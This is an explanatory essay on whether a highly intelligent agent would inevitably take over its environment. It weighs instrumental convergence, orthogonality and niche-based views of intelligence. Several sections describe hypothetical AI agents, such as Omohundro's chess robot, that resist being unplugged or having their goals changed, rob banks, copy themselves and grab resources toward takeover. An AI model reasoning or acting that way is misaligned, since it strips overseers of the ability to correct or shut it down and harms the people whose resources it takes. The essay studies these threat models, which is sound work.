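# Would Advanced Intelligence Inevitably Take Over Its Environment?

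## What the question asks

Philosophers of artificial intelligence disagree about whether a highly intelligent agent would take over its surroundings, and the question also draws on ecology and evolutionary biology. Suppose a company tells an AI system to make as many paperclips as possible, and the system then becomes far cleverer than the people who run it. Some expect it to seize factories, because more factories make more paperclips. Others reply that a system can be very good at making paperclips and still lack the means or inclination to seize anything.

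The paperclip example goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The same essay allows for a superintelligence whose top goal is to serve humanity and which has no desire to revolt, so Bostrom was not predicting that every intelligent machine would take over. Much of the later disagreement depends on what people mean by "intelligence".

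### Two meanings of intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To turn this into a number, they model an agent that sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards, which show how well the agent is doing. The environment can be a coin-guessing game, a chess match or almost any other problem. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in each environment at 1, work out how much of it the agent can expect to collect, and add up the results over every environment that a computer program can describe.

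There are infinitely many of those, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, on the principle (Occam's razor) that a simple explanation of what one has seen is the better bet. Each extra bit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves its weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much. In symbols:

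Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here Υ(π) is the intelligence of agent π, the sum runs over all environments μ, K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest description of μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions brought rewards scores higher, since it can pick up simple regularities in almost any environment.

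The weakness of this measure is its weights. They depend on K, which nobody can compute exactly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with descriptions of 100 bits or fewer almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. A more serious problem is that description lengths depend on the reference machine, roughly the programming language used for the descriptions. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the choice of machine matters so much that the measure is "entirely subjective". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) keeps the idea of a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, which seems reasonable. An agent that does better than another in every environment scores higher whatever the weights are,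 but when each does better in some environments, the ranking depends on the weights.

The rival definition treats intelligence as a skill suited to one kind of environment. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that evolution tuned humans to the tasks needed to survive in the physical world, and that people feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, who is weak compared with programs that are not especially hard to write. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has answered that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction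 of possible problems. The AI researcher François Chollet had already called human intelligence general only "in a limited sense". Pei Wang makes this shortage part of his definition, which *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses alongside Legg and Hutter's. He defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to one's environment with too little knowledge and too few resources.

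In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) accept that general intelligence means reaching many goals in many environments, but deny that any single scale can rank agents by their general intelligence. They argue that no finite thing succeeds everywhere, and that if humans were dropped into the deep sea or interstellar space, nearly all their plans would fail immediately.

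A careless choice between these definitions can settle the takeover question before anyone looks at the evidence. If "more intelligent" means better at reaching goals across more environments, a paperclip system that becomes vastly more intelligent has, by definition, become better at handling bankers, guards and rival firms, provided those are among the environments that count. If it means better fitted to one environment, the system may only have become better at bending wire. The underlying factual question is how far systems that improve at one kind of task also improve at others. Both definitions also leave open what an agent wants.

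### Niches, expansion and takeover

A niche is the range of conditions and resources in which an organism or system can maintain itself. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson (1957), in *Concluding Remarks*, described it geometrically. The lowest and highest water temperatures at which a species can survive and reproduce, for example, mark a range on one axis, and its salinity limits mark a range on a second. If the two factors act independently, these limits enclose a rectangle. Adding an axis for every other factor that matters to the species gives a many-dimensional region, its fundamental niche, which contains all the conditions in which it could live indefinitely. Its realised niche is the part it still holds when competitors are present. Holt (2009) restates the idea in *Bringing the Hutchinsonian niche into the 21st century*: a population inside its niche should last without newcomers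 from elsewhere, and one outside it faces extinction.

Hutchinson illustrates the difference with two small crustaceans of the British Isles. *Gammarus pulex* and *Gammarus deubeni* can both live in fresh water, but *pulex* can multiply two or three times as fast. If conditions stay constant, it will replace *deubeni* in a limited body of water that suits both. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion, the elimination of one of two competitors that depend on the same limiting resources. *G. deubeni* tolerates more salt, so it has a refuge in brackish water. However, it is also missing from some suitable places for no known reason.

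Machines have niches too. An AI system needs electricity and working hardware. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of a server left in the desert without power, which can do nothing. But niches can change, and Holt notes that organisms both build and destroy their own. An AI system that could build its own power stations would have a wider niche than one that could not, so we cannot tell from what AI systems need today how far a more capable one could spread.

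Expansion means that an agent or population gains control of more matter, energy, territory or computing power. Takeover is expansion to the point where other agents no longer decide what happens to them. An agent can expand without taking over, as when a firm buys a second factory.

### Four questions in one

Philosophers have already divided a narrower version of the problem into separate claims. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Joe Carlsmith's argument about AI catastrophe in six premises: (1) by 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI agents; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) agents with the intended goals will be much harder to build than agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use; (4) some of the latter will seek power over humans; (5) the problem will grow until humanity has lost control altogether; and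 (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. A critic can reject any one of these and accept the others.

For intelligence in general, which takes in animals and possible aliens as well as machines, "would it take over?" divides into four questions:

1. Would the agent have goals in the world?
2. Would expanding serve those goals?
3. Could the agent succeed?
4. Would selection favour expanders, whatever any agent wanted?

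**Goals.** A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. A very capable system might have neither. A route planner, for example, finds the shortest road without having any goal about whether someone drives it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds it "not at all obvious" that a sufficiently capable AI system must have goals in the external world, but thinks people will probably choose to build systems that do, because such systems can replace human labour. Legg and Hutter set the question aside because, although an intelligence with no objective might exist, nobody could observe it and it would have no practical consequences.

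Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources. Many of these are forms of power, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. But an agent might not pursue power even if power would help it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Thorstad therefore separates the claim that power would be useful from the claim that agents would pursue it, and both from the much stronger claim that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

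A system built to make paperclips might want to take over every factory on earth but have no way to get even one. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence would quite possibly be unrivalled and able to bring about almost any outcome. Whether that is right depends on how strong its rivals are, what is physically possible and how much good planning can achieve. None of these follows from what the system wants.

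Selection is the process by which variants that persist or copy themselves more become more common. It doesn't require wanting anything. *G. pulex* becomes more common in England's rivers because it breeds faster, without any aim of taking them over. Legg and Hutter remark that if success were measured by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. *The Selfish Machine*, in discussing minds far superior to ours, treats "a human-like desire for domination" as a separate condition and leaves open where such a desire would come from.

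An agent takes over on purpose only if it has goals, taking over would serve them, and it succeeds. Selection could also fill the world with things that expand without planning to take over. This requires a population of variants and time, whereas a single determined agent could in principle take over without selection.

### Inevitable, likely by default, possible

People on both sides slide between three strengths of claim, and the evidence that would support or sink each one is different.

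Takeover is inevitable only if every sufficiently capable agent would attempt it and succeed. One counterexample refutes that, and counterexamples are easy to describe. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* adds agents whose goals are easy to satisfy and agents that care only about the near future. These count as counterexamples even if nobody would build such agents, and however rarely they would arise.

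A default is a tendency that holds unless something removes it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) made such a claim in *The Basic AI Drives*, which describes tendencies that will be present in AI systems "unless explicitly counteracted". Occasional exceptions do not refute this claim. Supporting it requires evidence about what proportion of agents have these tendencies, and therefore a statement of which agents are being counted.

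Tarsney defines three degrees to which power can be a convergent goal. The definitions concern an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value. Its final goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and it chooses between two situations, one of which gives it more power. Power is a "weakly" convergent goal if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful situation as the other, "strictly" convergent if it is more likely to, and "absolutely" convergent if it is practically certain to. Strict convergence is enough for a default, but a 51 per cent chance would satisfy it. Evolution, training or upbringing shapes the goals of real agents, so a result about random goals needs further support before it predicts what any actual system will do. Tarsney adds that getting from such a default to catastrophe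 also requires assuming that developers could not be very confident of having trained the tendency out, and that a superhuman agent that valued power would be catastrophically dangerous.

Showing that a takeover is possible requires much less, only a coherent story such as Bostrom's about an AI that makes paperclips. Such a story is enough to refute the claim that great intelligence guarantees good behaviour, but it doesn't show how likely a takeover is. If an AI system grabbed resources in a single test, that would likewise prove that such behaviour can happen. It would be evidence that AI systems behave this way by default only if the test resembled the conditions in which they usually work.

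### Three positions

On the expansion view, a sufficiently capable agent would by default expand as far as it could, because resources help with almost any final goal.

On the niche view, intelligence is useful only relative to particular environments, so greater intelligence would not necessarily help an agent outside the environments that suit it.

Others think the drive to expand comes from selection, not from intelligence. If so, a mind that arose some other way might never have it, however capable it became.

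## The case that a capable agent would expand

The modern expansion view comes mainly from Omohundro; Bostrom, who developed it further in *Superintelligence* (2014); and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that even an agent with a harmless goal would have reasons to gather resources and stop others from interfering, and that a more intelligent agent would be more likely to notice those reasons. None of them assumes that the agent is greedy, hostile or afraid of death.

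### The chess robot

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) calls a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however people built it. His main example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. Saying that the robot "wants" to win does not imply that it has feelings.

If a robot built to win games misbehaves, its owner may try to unplug it. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a plan that keeps the robot running scores better by its own measure than one that lets the owner unplug it. Omohundro (2016) adds in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that a nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining this to friends.

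The robot also has a use for resources. More computing power would help it choose better moves, and money would buy chess books and tutors. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, concludes that it would have reason to break into computers and rob banks. A human chess enthusiast could use the money too, but also cares about other things. The robot's goal gives value only to won games, so theft or even murder counts against a plan only if it leads to fewer wins. Such crimes probably would cost a weak robot wins, since the police would catch it and switch it off, but the argument is more worrying for a robot that could get away with them.

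Other agents can also change the robot's goal. If someone rewrote it to include checkers, the robot would play less chess, which is worse by its present goal, so it has a reason to resist the change. Other agents may also own things the robot could use. It might trade for them, trick the owners or steal, depending on which works best. It is better for the robot to get resources early, because it can use them for longer and keep rivals from having them.

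More matter, energy or computing power would raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal or let it achieve more of it. The agent would therefore gather resources, and because others might interfere, it would also remove obstacles. To an onlooker, this may look like ambition. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) argues that we have no reason to expect artificial agents to lust for power, since they would not share our evolutionary history, but that they could meet nearly any goal better with more resources.

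### Goals that many agents would share

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) turned this reasoning into the instrumental convergence thesis. It lists five things that would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals: surviving, keeping those goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drives" for these because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. People file tax returns because not filing would interfere with many of their other plans, but nobody would say they have a drive to file.

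Each of the five has exceptions. A program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive, provided that something with its goals carries on. An agent might deliberately change its own goals so that others can trust its promises, and Omohundro imagines a very poor system taking a marketer's payment to adopt the goal of promoting the marketer's products. More intelligence is not always useful. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

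Bostrom introduces the thesis by saying that "almost any intelligent agent" would be likely to pursue some of these goals, but in the formal statement he claims only that "many" would. The second claim is much weaker, since many agents could still be a small share of the possible ones. Later theorems about power are attempts to establish how large that share is. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenges the use of instrumental convergence in arguments for catastrophe.

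Bostrom links intelligence to expansion only by claiming that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it. This is why he concentrates on superintelligence. A less intelligent agent can have the same reason to gather resources. A dim chess robot, for example, would also win more games with a faster computer, but it might never work this out.

### Why intelligence would not supply better goals

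Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The name comes from axes at right angles on a graph, where a point can move along one without moving along the other. The thesis answers many people's first reaction to the paperclip story, which is that a truly intelligent machine would realise that paperclips are pointless. If intelligence reliably brought benevolence, or contentment with little, a chess robot would become less single-minded as it became cleverer, and the argument that it would expand would fail at its first step.

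Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have room for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning.

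Yudkowsky and Soares make a more direct argument in *Orthogonality*, part of the online companion to their book. In their example, someone who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family can work out how to make them efficiently without finding them interesting, and won't stop making them after realising that they are boring. Another mind could do the same calculations with the results directly determining its actions, so that it does whatever produces the most cubes. It could also predict what humans consider right, and do very well in an ethics exam, without any of this affecting what it does.

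This seems a convincing argument that such a mind is possible, but it does not show that anyone is likely to build one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that orthogonality has no bearing on how hard it is to give an AI a particular goal, and Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* likewise treats it as a claim about which designs are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending this possibility and then arguing as if they had shown that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated in practice.

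MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, gives a separate argument that AI systems are likely to develop bad goals. In *The Problem*, MIRI compares training an AI to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but left them with a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste once led people to good nutrition and now leads them to junk food. MIRI argues that training an AI to behave well may similarly give it goals that only happen to produce good behaviour during training.

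The orthogonality thesis also counts against the claim that takeover is inevitable, because it allows for a superintelligence that wants to leave everyone else alone. Arbital contrasts orthogonality with "inevitablist" theses, such as the claim that every AI will end up valuing only its own survival.

### Why a modest goal might not help

Bostrom argues that an agent could go on acquiring resources without limit even if, as a safeguard, it were given a goal it could finish, such as making exactly 32 paperclips.

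Let success be worth 1 and failure 0, so that the expected value of a plan is just its probability of success. The agent has made its paperclips and is 99.9 per cent sure that there are 100 good ones. There remains one chance in a thousand that it miscounted or that a paperclip is faulty. Another inspection would catch nine out of ten such mistakes and let the agent fix them, which raises the probability of success to 99.99 per cent. The gain is

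0.9999 − 0.999 = 0.0009

or nine ten-thousandths of the goal's full value. A further inspection of the same quality adds 0.00009, and the one after that 0.000009. These are tiny amounts, but an expected-utility maximiser acts on any gain, however small. If inspections cost it nothing and it has nothing better to do, it will never stop inspecting, and it will keep acquiring whatever instruments and computers help it to inspect.

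The result assumes that the agent gives up nothing to get the extra resources. Bostrom acknowledges this, saying that the agent could behave this way "if there were no relevant cost". Suppose instead that each inspection uses up 0.0001 of the goal's value. The agent carries out the inspection worth 0.0009 but stops before the next one, which is worth only 0.00009. Because the gains shrink tenfold each time, any fixed loss per inspection will eventually stop the agent, and it will continue for ever only if the loss shrinks about as fast.

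Expanding can also be risky. All future inspections together can add at most 0.001, so the agent should not seize a factory if doing so carries much more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the paperclips. But if there were already a 5 per cent chance that somebody would take them, defending them could be worth up to about 0.05. So an agent with a modest goal has most reason to expand when it perceives a threat or when it can expand safely with few resources.

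Yudkowsky and Soares think real AI systems would have many goals rather than one. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they point out that people want only so much oxygen, but most would keep improving the world for a long time if it were easy. Someone with both desires is never fully satisfied. An AI with thousands of goals would never be satisfied either if it could always do more about just one of them, such as protecting something until the end of time. Even an AI that only wanted one car to be red could keep making sure it was red, and build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

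A complicated set of goals probably includes at least one that more resources would serve. But it might also include a goal that weighs against taking them, such as a strong wish not to harm people, and then the outcome depends on which matters more to the agent. Much also depends on how an AI can get what it wants. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares an AI's easily satisfied preferences to hunger. Almost anyone would steal if that were the only way to eat, but people with enough food don't have that reason to steal. The essay proposes satisfying these preferences so that the AI doesn't have to get around its developers to satisfy them itself.

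One could also try to build an agent that satisfices, meaning that it stops at "good enough" instead of pursuing every small further gain. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a lazy person who could easily create a hard-working servant might well do so, and that a lazy AI might likewise build a tireless AI or remove its own laziness. It might, but an agent that merely doesn't mind building a tireless AI has no particular reason to build one, unless that is the easiest way to get the job done. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* gives a deeper reason. It predicts that a mind built to push the world in some direction will be simpler and more stable than one built to push only a little and never create anything that pushes harder. This prediction draws on earlier research on the problem, but it concerns minds that nobody has yet built.

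### Why the reach would be so large

The argument so far doesn't explain why an agent would go beyond building a few extra factories. People also want more resources, and most never try to rule the world. Proponents of the expansion view think AI would differ because it could copy itself, improve itself and build machines that build more machines.

An agent can protect its goal by copying itself. One fire can destroy a chess robot that runs in a single building, but a thousand copies in different places would be much harder to destroy. Omohundro adds that several copies working together might achieve more than one could alone. The copies would also agree on their goal, which the members of a human organisation may not.

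An agent benefits from improving itself for as long as it exists. If the robot found a better way of choosing moves, it could use it in every later game. *The Problem* notes that the size of the human birth canal limited how large our ancestors' brains could grow, while giving an AI ten times as much computing power is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. If a smarter AI is better at making itself smarter still, each improvement could help produce the next, a process the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion".

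Machines that build machines would do the most to reduce the resources an agent needs to expand. Bostrom imagines von Neumann probes, spacecraft that repair and copy themselves using the materials they find. An agent would need to develop and launch only one successful probe, whose descendants would spread outwards at some fraction of the speed of light. This is how he answers the objection in the paperclip example that expansion takes resources. If each additional planet takes almost no extra resources to acquire, even a very slight benefit would justify taking it. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to defend it or to calculate better ways of running it.

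An impatient agent might still expand. Bostrom considers an agent that gives less weight to results the further off they are. Today, it would hardly care what a probe launched in a hundred million years might collect, but it would care just as little about the resources used to launch it, so its impatience doesn't change how the two compare. This doesn't apply to the first probe, which the agent would have to spend resources on now.

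None of these writers thinks an agent would need to hate anyone for its expansion to become a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity's position with that of chimpanzees, which are endangered even though many people care about them, because people also want land and wood. Having space elsewhere doesn't stop humans from taking the chimpanzees' land too. An AI could use both the earth and the stars, and it would start with the earth because it is already here. In *Instrumental Convergence*, they add that people could build a rival superintelligence, which gives the first one a reason to act quickly. Several superintelligences would not necessarily protect anyone, since those that had agreed to share resources would not want to divide them further with newcomers.

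### What kind of agent this describes

This reasoning applies to an agent with a lasting goal about the world. MIRI argues that very capable AI systems will probably be like this, because solving problems over a long period is "essentially the same thing" as pursuing a goal. A large engineering project always runs into unplanned trouble, so a system has to keep trying and be good at getting around obstacles to finish it. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* gives the example of a blender. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

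MIRI's example of such persistence is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which adapts when an opponent blocks its plans and never eases off. But Stockfish plays chess far better than any human and does nothing that Omohundro predicts of the chess robot. It chooses only between chess moves, so it can't choose to stop someone from unplugging the computer. A system can therefore be relentless and superhuman without having any goal about the world outside its task. MIRI's argument is stronger for systems that do long projects in the real world, because their plans must take account of people, money and electricity. Even those systems might have goals that end with the project, in which case they would have no use for resources that arrive afterward.

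The argument also assumes that the agent would act on its reasons for expanding. The chess robot robs banks because nothing in its goal counts against robbery, but an agent that also cared about other people might not rob them. Omohundro therefore recommended giving AI systems cooperative goals and creating laws to restrain them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could care deeply about humans, but doubt that anyone knows how to build one that does with current methods.

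Finally, the benefits of expanding have to outweigh the effort and resources required. Bostrom's strongest claim, that a very wide range of final goals would lead to unlimited resource acquisition, applies only to a superintelligence with no serious rivals. An agent without the technology to gather resources efficiently, or to turn them into something useful, may do better to stay as it is. If an agent has rivals of about equal power, they may already hold everything within reach. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence unsure whether it has such rivals would face strategic considerations "that we do not currently fully comprehend".

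## The case that intelligence works only within particular niches

Supporters of the niche view doubt that an agent could become good at everything a takeover would require. They think humans are specialised for human life, much as octopuses are for octopus life. If they are right, an AI system could become brilliant at its job without getting any better at seizing factories. François Chollet made a similar argument in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), an essay disputing that an AI could rapidly make itself far cleverer, as did the technology writer Kevin Kelly in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years, has argued similarly more recently.

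They tend to run together three claims:

1. Minds are bundles of skills that suit a particular body and world.
2. No method of solving problems is the best in all possible worlds.
3. Intelligence is worth its cost only in some environments.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. The claim about all possible worlds is a mathematical result that would hold even if human brains could learn anything. A machine that could learn anything might still not be worth the electricity needed to run it in a place with nothing useful to learn.

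### Skills that suit a body and a world

Chollet argued that improving an agent's brain alone cannot make it arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not raise a factory's output. In his view, intelligence also depends on the agent's body and upbringing. A new human brain placed in an octopus at the bottom of the ocean might not survive more than a few days, because it is innately set up for hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head. Chollet also said that children who grow up in the wild can no longer acquire language when they return to society.

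In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky accepts that the part of the brain that controls movement may be this inflexible. But he argues that people could probably learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot from a control desk, much as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which none of their distant ancestors did. A brain badly suited to a body may still work out how to control that body.

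Kelly rejects the idea that intelligence is a ladder, with animals on the lower rungs, humans above them and AI systems about to climb past. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly therefore calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He expects AI systems to think differently from humans, not simply better.

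LeCun went further on a podcast in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that humans only seem general to themselves. As one example, he said people play chess badly because they cannot hold enough possible sequences of moves in memory. Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, meaning success at every possible task. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it is learning. But he was impressed that human brains, which evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

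The two men disagree less than their language suggests. Both think that human abilities have limits and that humans can learn many things evolution never prepared them for. Hassabis's point about the invention of chess is stronger than his claim that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, because it is about what real brains have done.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives better evidence that human minds are specialised. People can look at a small number of points on a flat page and find a route through all of them that is close to the shortest possible. When they have to find the longest route instead, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. The two puzzles look almost identical, but only the first resembles finding one's way home. People are also good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in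 three and hopeless in four.

In the same paper, however, Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the African savanna but can also climb Everest and swim across lakes, though they could not survive on Venus. He thinks evolution likewise made human minds adaptable, so they work well far outside the conditions that shaped them, but still only in a small part of all conceivable conditions. He denies that the mind is merely a collection of special-purpose programs, and he sees no reason why a machine could not be more general than a human.

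LeCun's position is just as compatible with powerful machines. In a paper with Goldfeder and colleagues, he urges researchers to aim for AI that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do". Those tasks include running a bank and commanding an army. Somebody can therefore believe that human intelligence is highly specialised and still expect machines to overtake it in every area that matters to humans. The claim that minds are tuned to a particular body and environment is largely true of animals and people, but it doesn't limit the range of environments another mind could handle.

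### No free lunch

Chollet's 2017 essay also gave a mathematical argument that general intelligence does not exist. He wrote that "we know this for a fact" because of the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready published a well-known version of the theorem in 1997. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives a version about classifiers, which are programs that sort examples into categories. In this version, no classifier does better than random guessing on examples it has not seen, if one averages over every way the world could be and counts each as equally likely.

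A small case shows why. There are eight strings of three bits:

000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111

Suppose a player sees the first two bits of a three-bit string and has to guess the third. One natural rule is to repeat the second bit, which is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111 and wrong for the other four strings. Guessing the opposite of the second bit is right for those other four. Always guessing 0 is right for the four strings that end in 0.

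No rule can do better than these. Each pair of opening bits belongs to two strings, one ending in 0 and one ending in 1, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other, and every rule is right for half of the eight strings. The same holds for longer strings. Even after a thousand zeros in a row, a player has no more reason to expect a 0 than a 1, because the strings that continue each way are equally likely.

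Now suppose that each bit has a 90 per cent chance of being the same as the one before it. The strings 000 and 111 each turn up 40.5 per cent of the time, while 010 and 101 each turn up 0.5 per cent of the time. Repeating the last bit is now right 90 per cent of the time, and switching is right 10 per cent. The same two rules now perform differently because the world has a pattern that suits one of them.

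### Why one structured world changes the result

The theorem is correct, but it bears on general intelligence only if the world is as patternless as the average over all possible worlds. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure patterns much as Legg and Hutter measure the simplicity of environments, by the length of the shortest program. A short program can print a million zeros, while a string without a pattern has no program much shorter than itself. The chance that a program 21 bits shorter than a random string could produce it is less than one in a million. Real data are far more patterned than random strings. Goldblum and colleagues found that they could greatly compress the labels of many real datasets, including collections of images.

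*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, gives the exact condition under which all methods of searching for the best option do equally well on average. If all the problems in a set are equally likely, the condition is that shuffling the scores among the options always produces another problem in the set. For example, going uphill is a sensible way to look for the highest point of a foggy landscape because neighbouring points have similar heights. Shuffling the heights at random would make this method useless, but the result would not resemble a real landscape. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

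Chollet himself made this point in the 2019 paper, two years after his essay, noting that our universe, with its particular laws of physics, is a specialised environment whose tasks are not spread evenly over all possible problems. Wolpert (2020) likewise writes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the theorems are "in no sense" an argument for treating all problems as equally likely. That assumption is a tool for proving other results.

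*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) quotes an earlier argument of Wolpert's that people who assume a friendlier world need to justify the assumption, since a different assumption would favour a different method. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz replies that treating all possible worlds as equally likely is itself a strong opinion, because it makes a person certain in advance that the world is irregular. This is the old problem of induction, that nobody can prove without circular reasoning that the future will resemble the past. But the niche view needs induction as much as its critics do. Without it, we could not infer anything about the next octopus from those already studied.

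A world with patterns does not automatically favour general learners, since a specialist could be built around one particular pattern. The advantage of generality appears when an agent does not know which pattern it will meet. Suppose some worlds have bits that usually repeat and others have bits that usually switch. A player could count how often each has happened so far and bet on whichever is more common. Once the player has seen enough bits, the rules do as follows:

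| Rule | All strings equally likely | Bits repeat 90% of the time | Bits switch 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last bit | 50% right | 90% right | 10% right |
| Switch every time | 50% right | 10% right | 90% right |
| Always guess 0 | 50% right | 50% right | 50% right |
| Count, then bet on the more common | 50% right | 90% right | 90% right |

Counting doesn't beat either specialist in that specialist's best world, and it makes some extra mistakes at the start. But it does well in both patterned worlds and does no worse than the specialists in the random one.

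Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet illustrates this more fully with a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula, puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After four heads and no tails, it gives 5/6. If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, someone who started out certain of that figure would do best from the first toss, but a person using Laplace's rule would have a rough idea after a dozen tosses and a good estimate after a couple of hundred. If the coin instead lands heads 7 per cent of the time, the first person would go on expecting heads, while the person using Laplace's rule would soon correct their estimate. People are more general still, because they can also spot a repeating sequence such as heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule treats as a coin that lands heads a third of the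 time.

These examples are artificial, but Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether networks designed for one kind of data could learn from another kind taken from the real world. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and web page clicks, rearranged each row into a small picture, and gave the pictures to neural networks designed to recognise images. The networks learned patterns that held for new cases, even though neighbouring pixels in these pictures had no special connection. The researchers' explanation is that the networks tend to learn simple patterns and the data tend to contain them.

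This is good evidence that a design for one kind of problem can work on others. It does not show that an image network predicts airline delays as well as a purpose-built method, and all the data came from subjects that people thought worth recording. Still, the result is enough to answer the argument from the theorem. A broad learner has to succeed only in this world, rather than in every possible one, and the same kinds of pattern turn up in many parts of this world.

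### When intelligence is worth its cost

The claim about energy use survives these objections, because it does not depend on counting worlds that nobody will ever meet. Where bits repeat 90 per cent of the time, no method can be right more than 90 per cent of the time, and the simplest rule already achieves that. A bigger brain would use more energy without predicting any better, and the same is true where bits are random. Keeping track of past bits helps only if the player does not know which kind of world this is, or if the world sometimes changes. More elaborate thinking is worthwhile only where there are more complicated patterns to find, the agent can use them, and the benefit outweighs the energy spent on thinking. This may be why most animals manage with small brains.

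Handling more tasks can also make a system worse at each one. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an agent with a limited supply of energy has less to spend on each task as the number of tasks grows. They say that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, would probably make worse predictions if it also had to fold laundry. Kelly compares a general-purpose mind to a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs but none of them very well. He adds that two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can outdo people at any physical feat, but no single machine beats an average person at everything.

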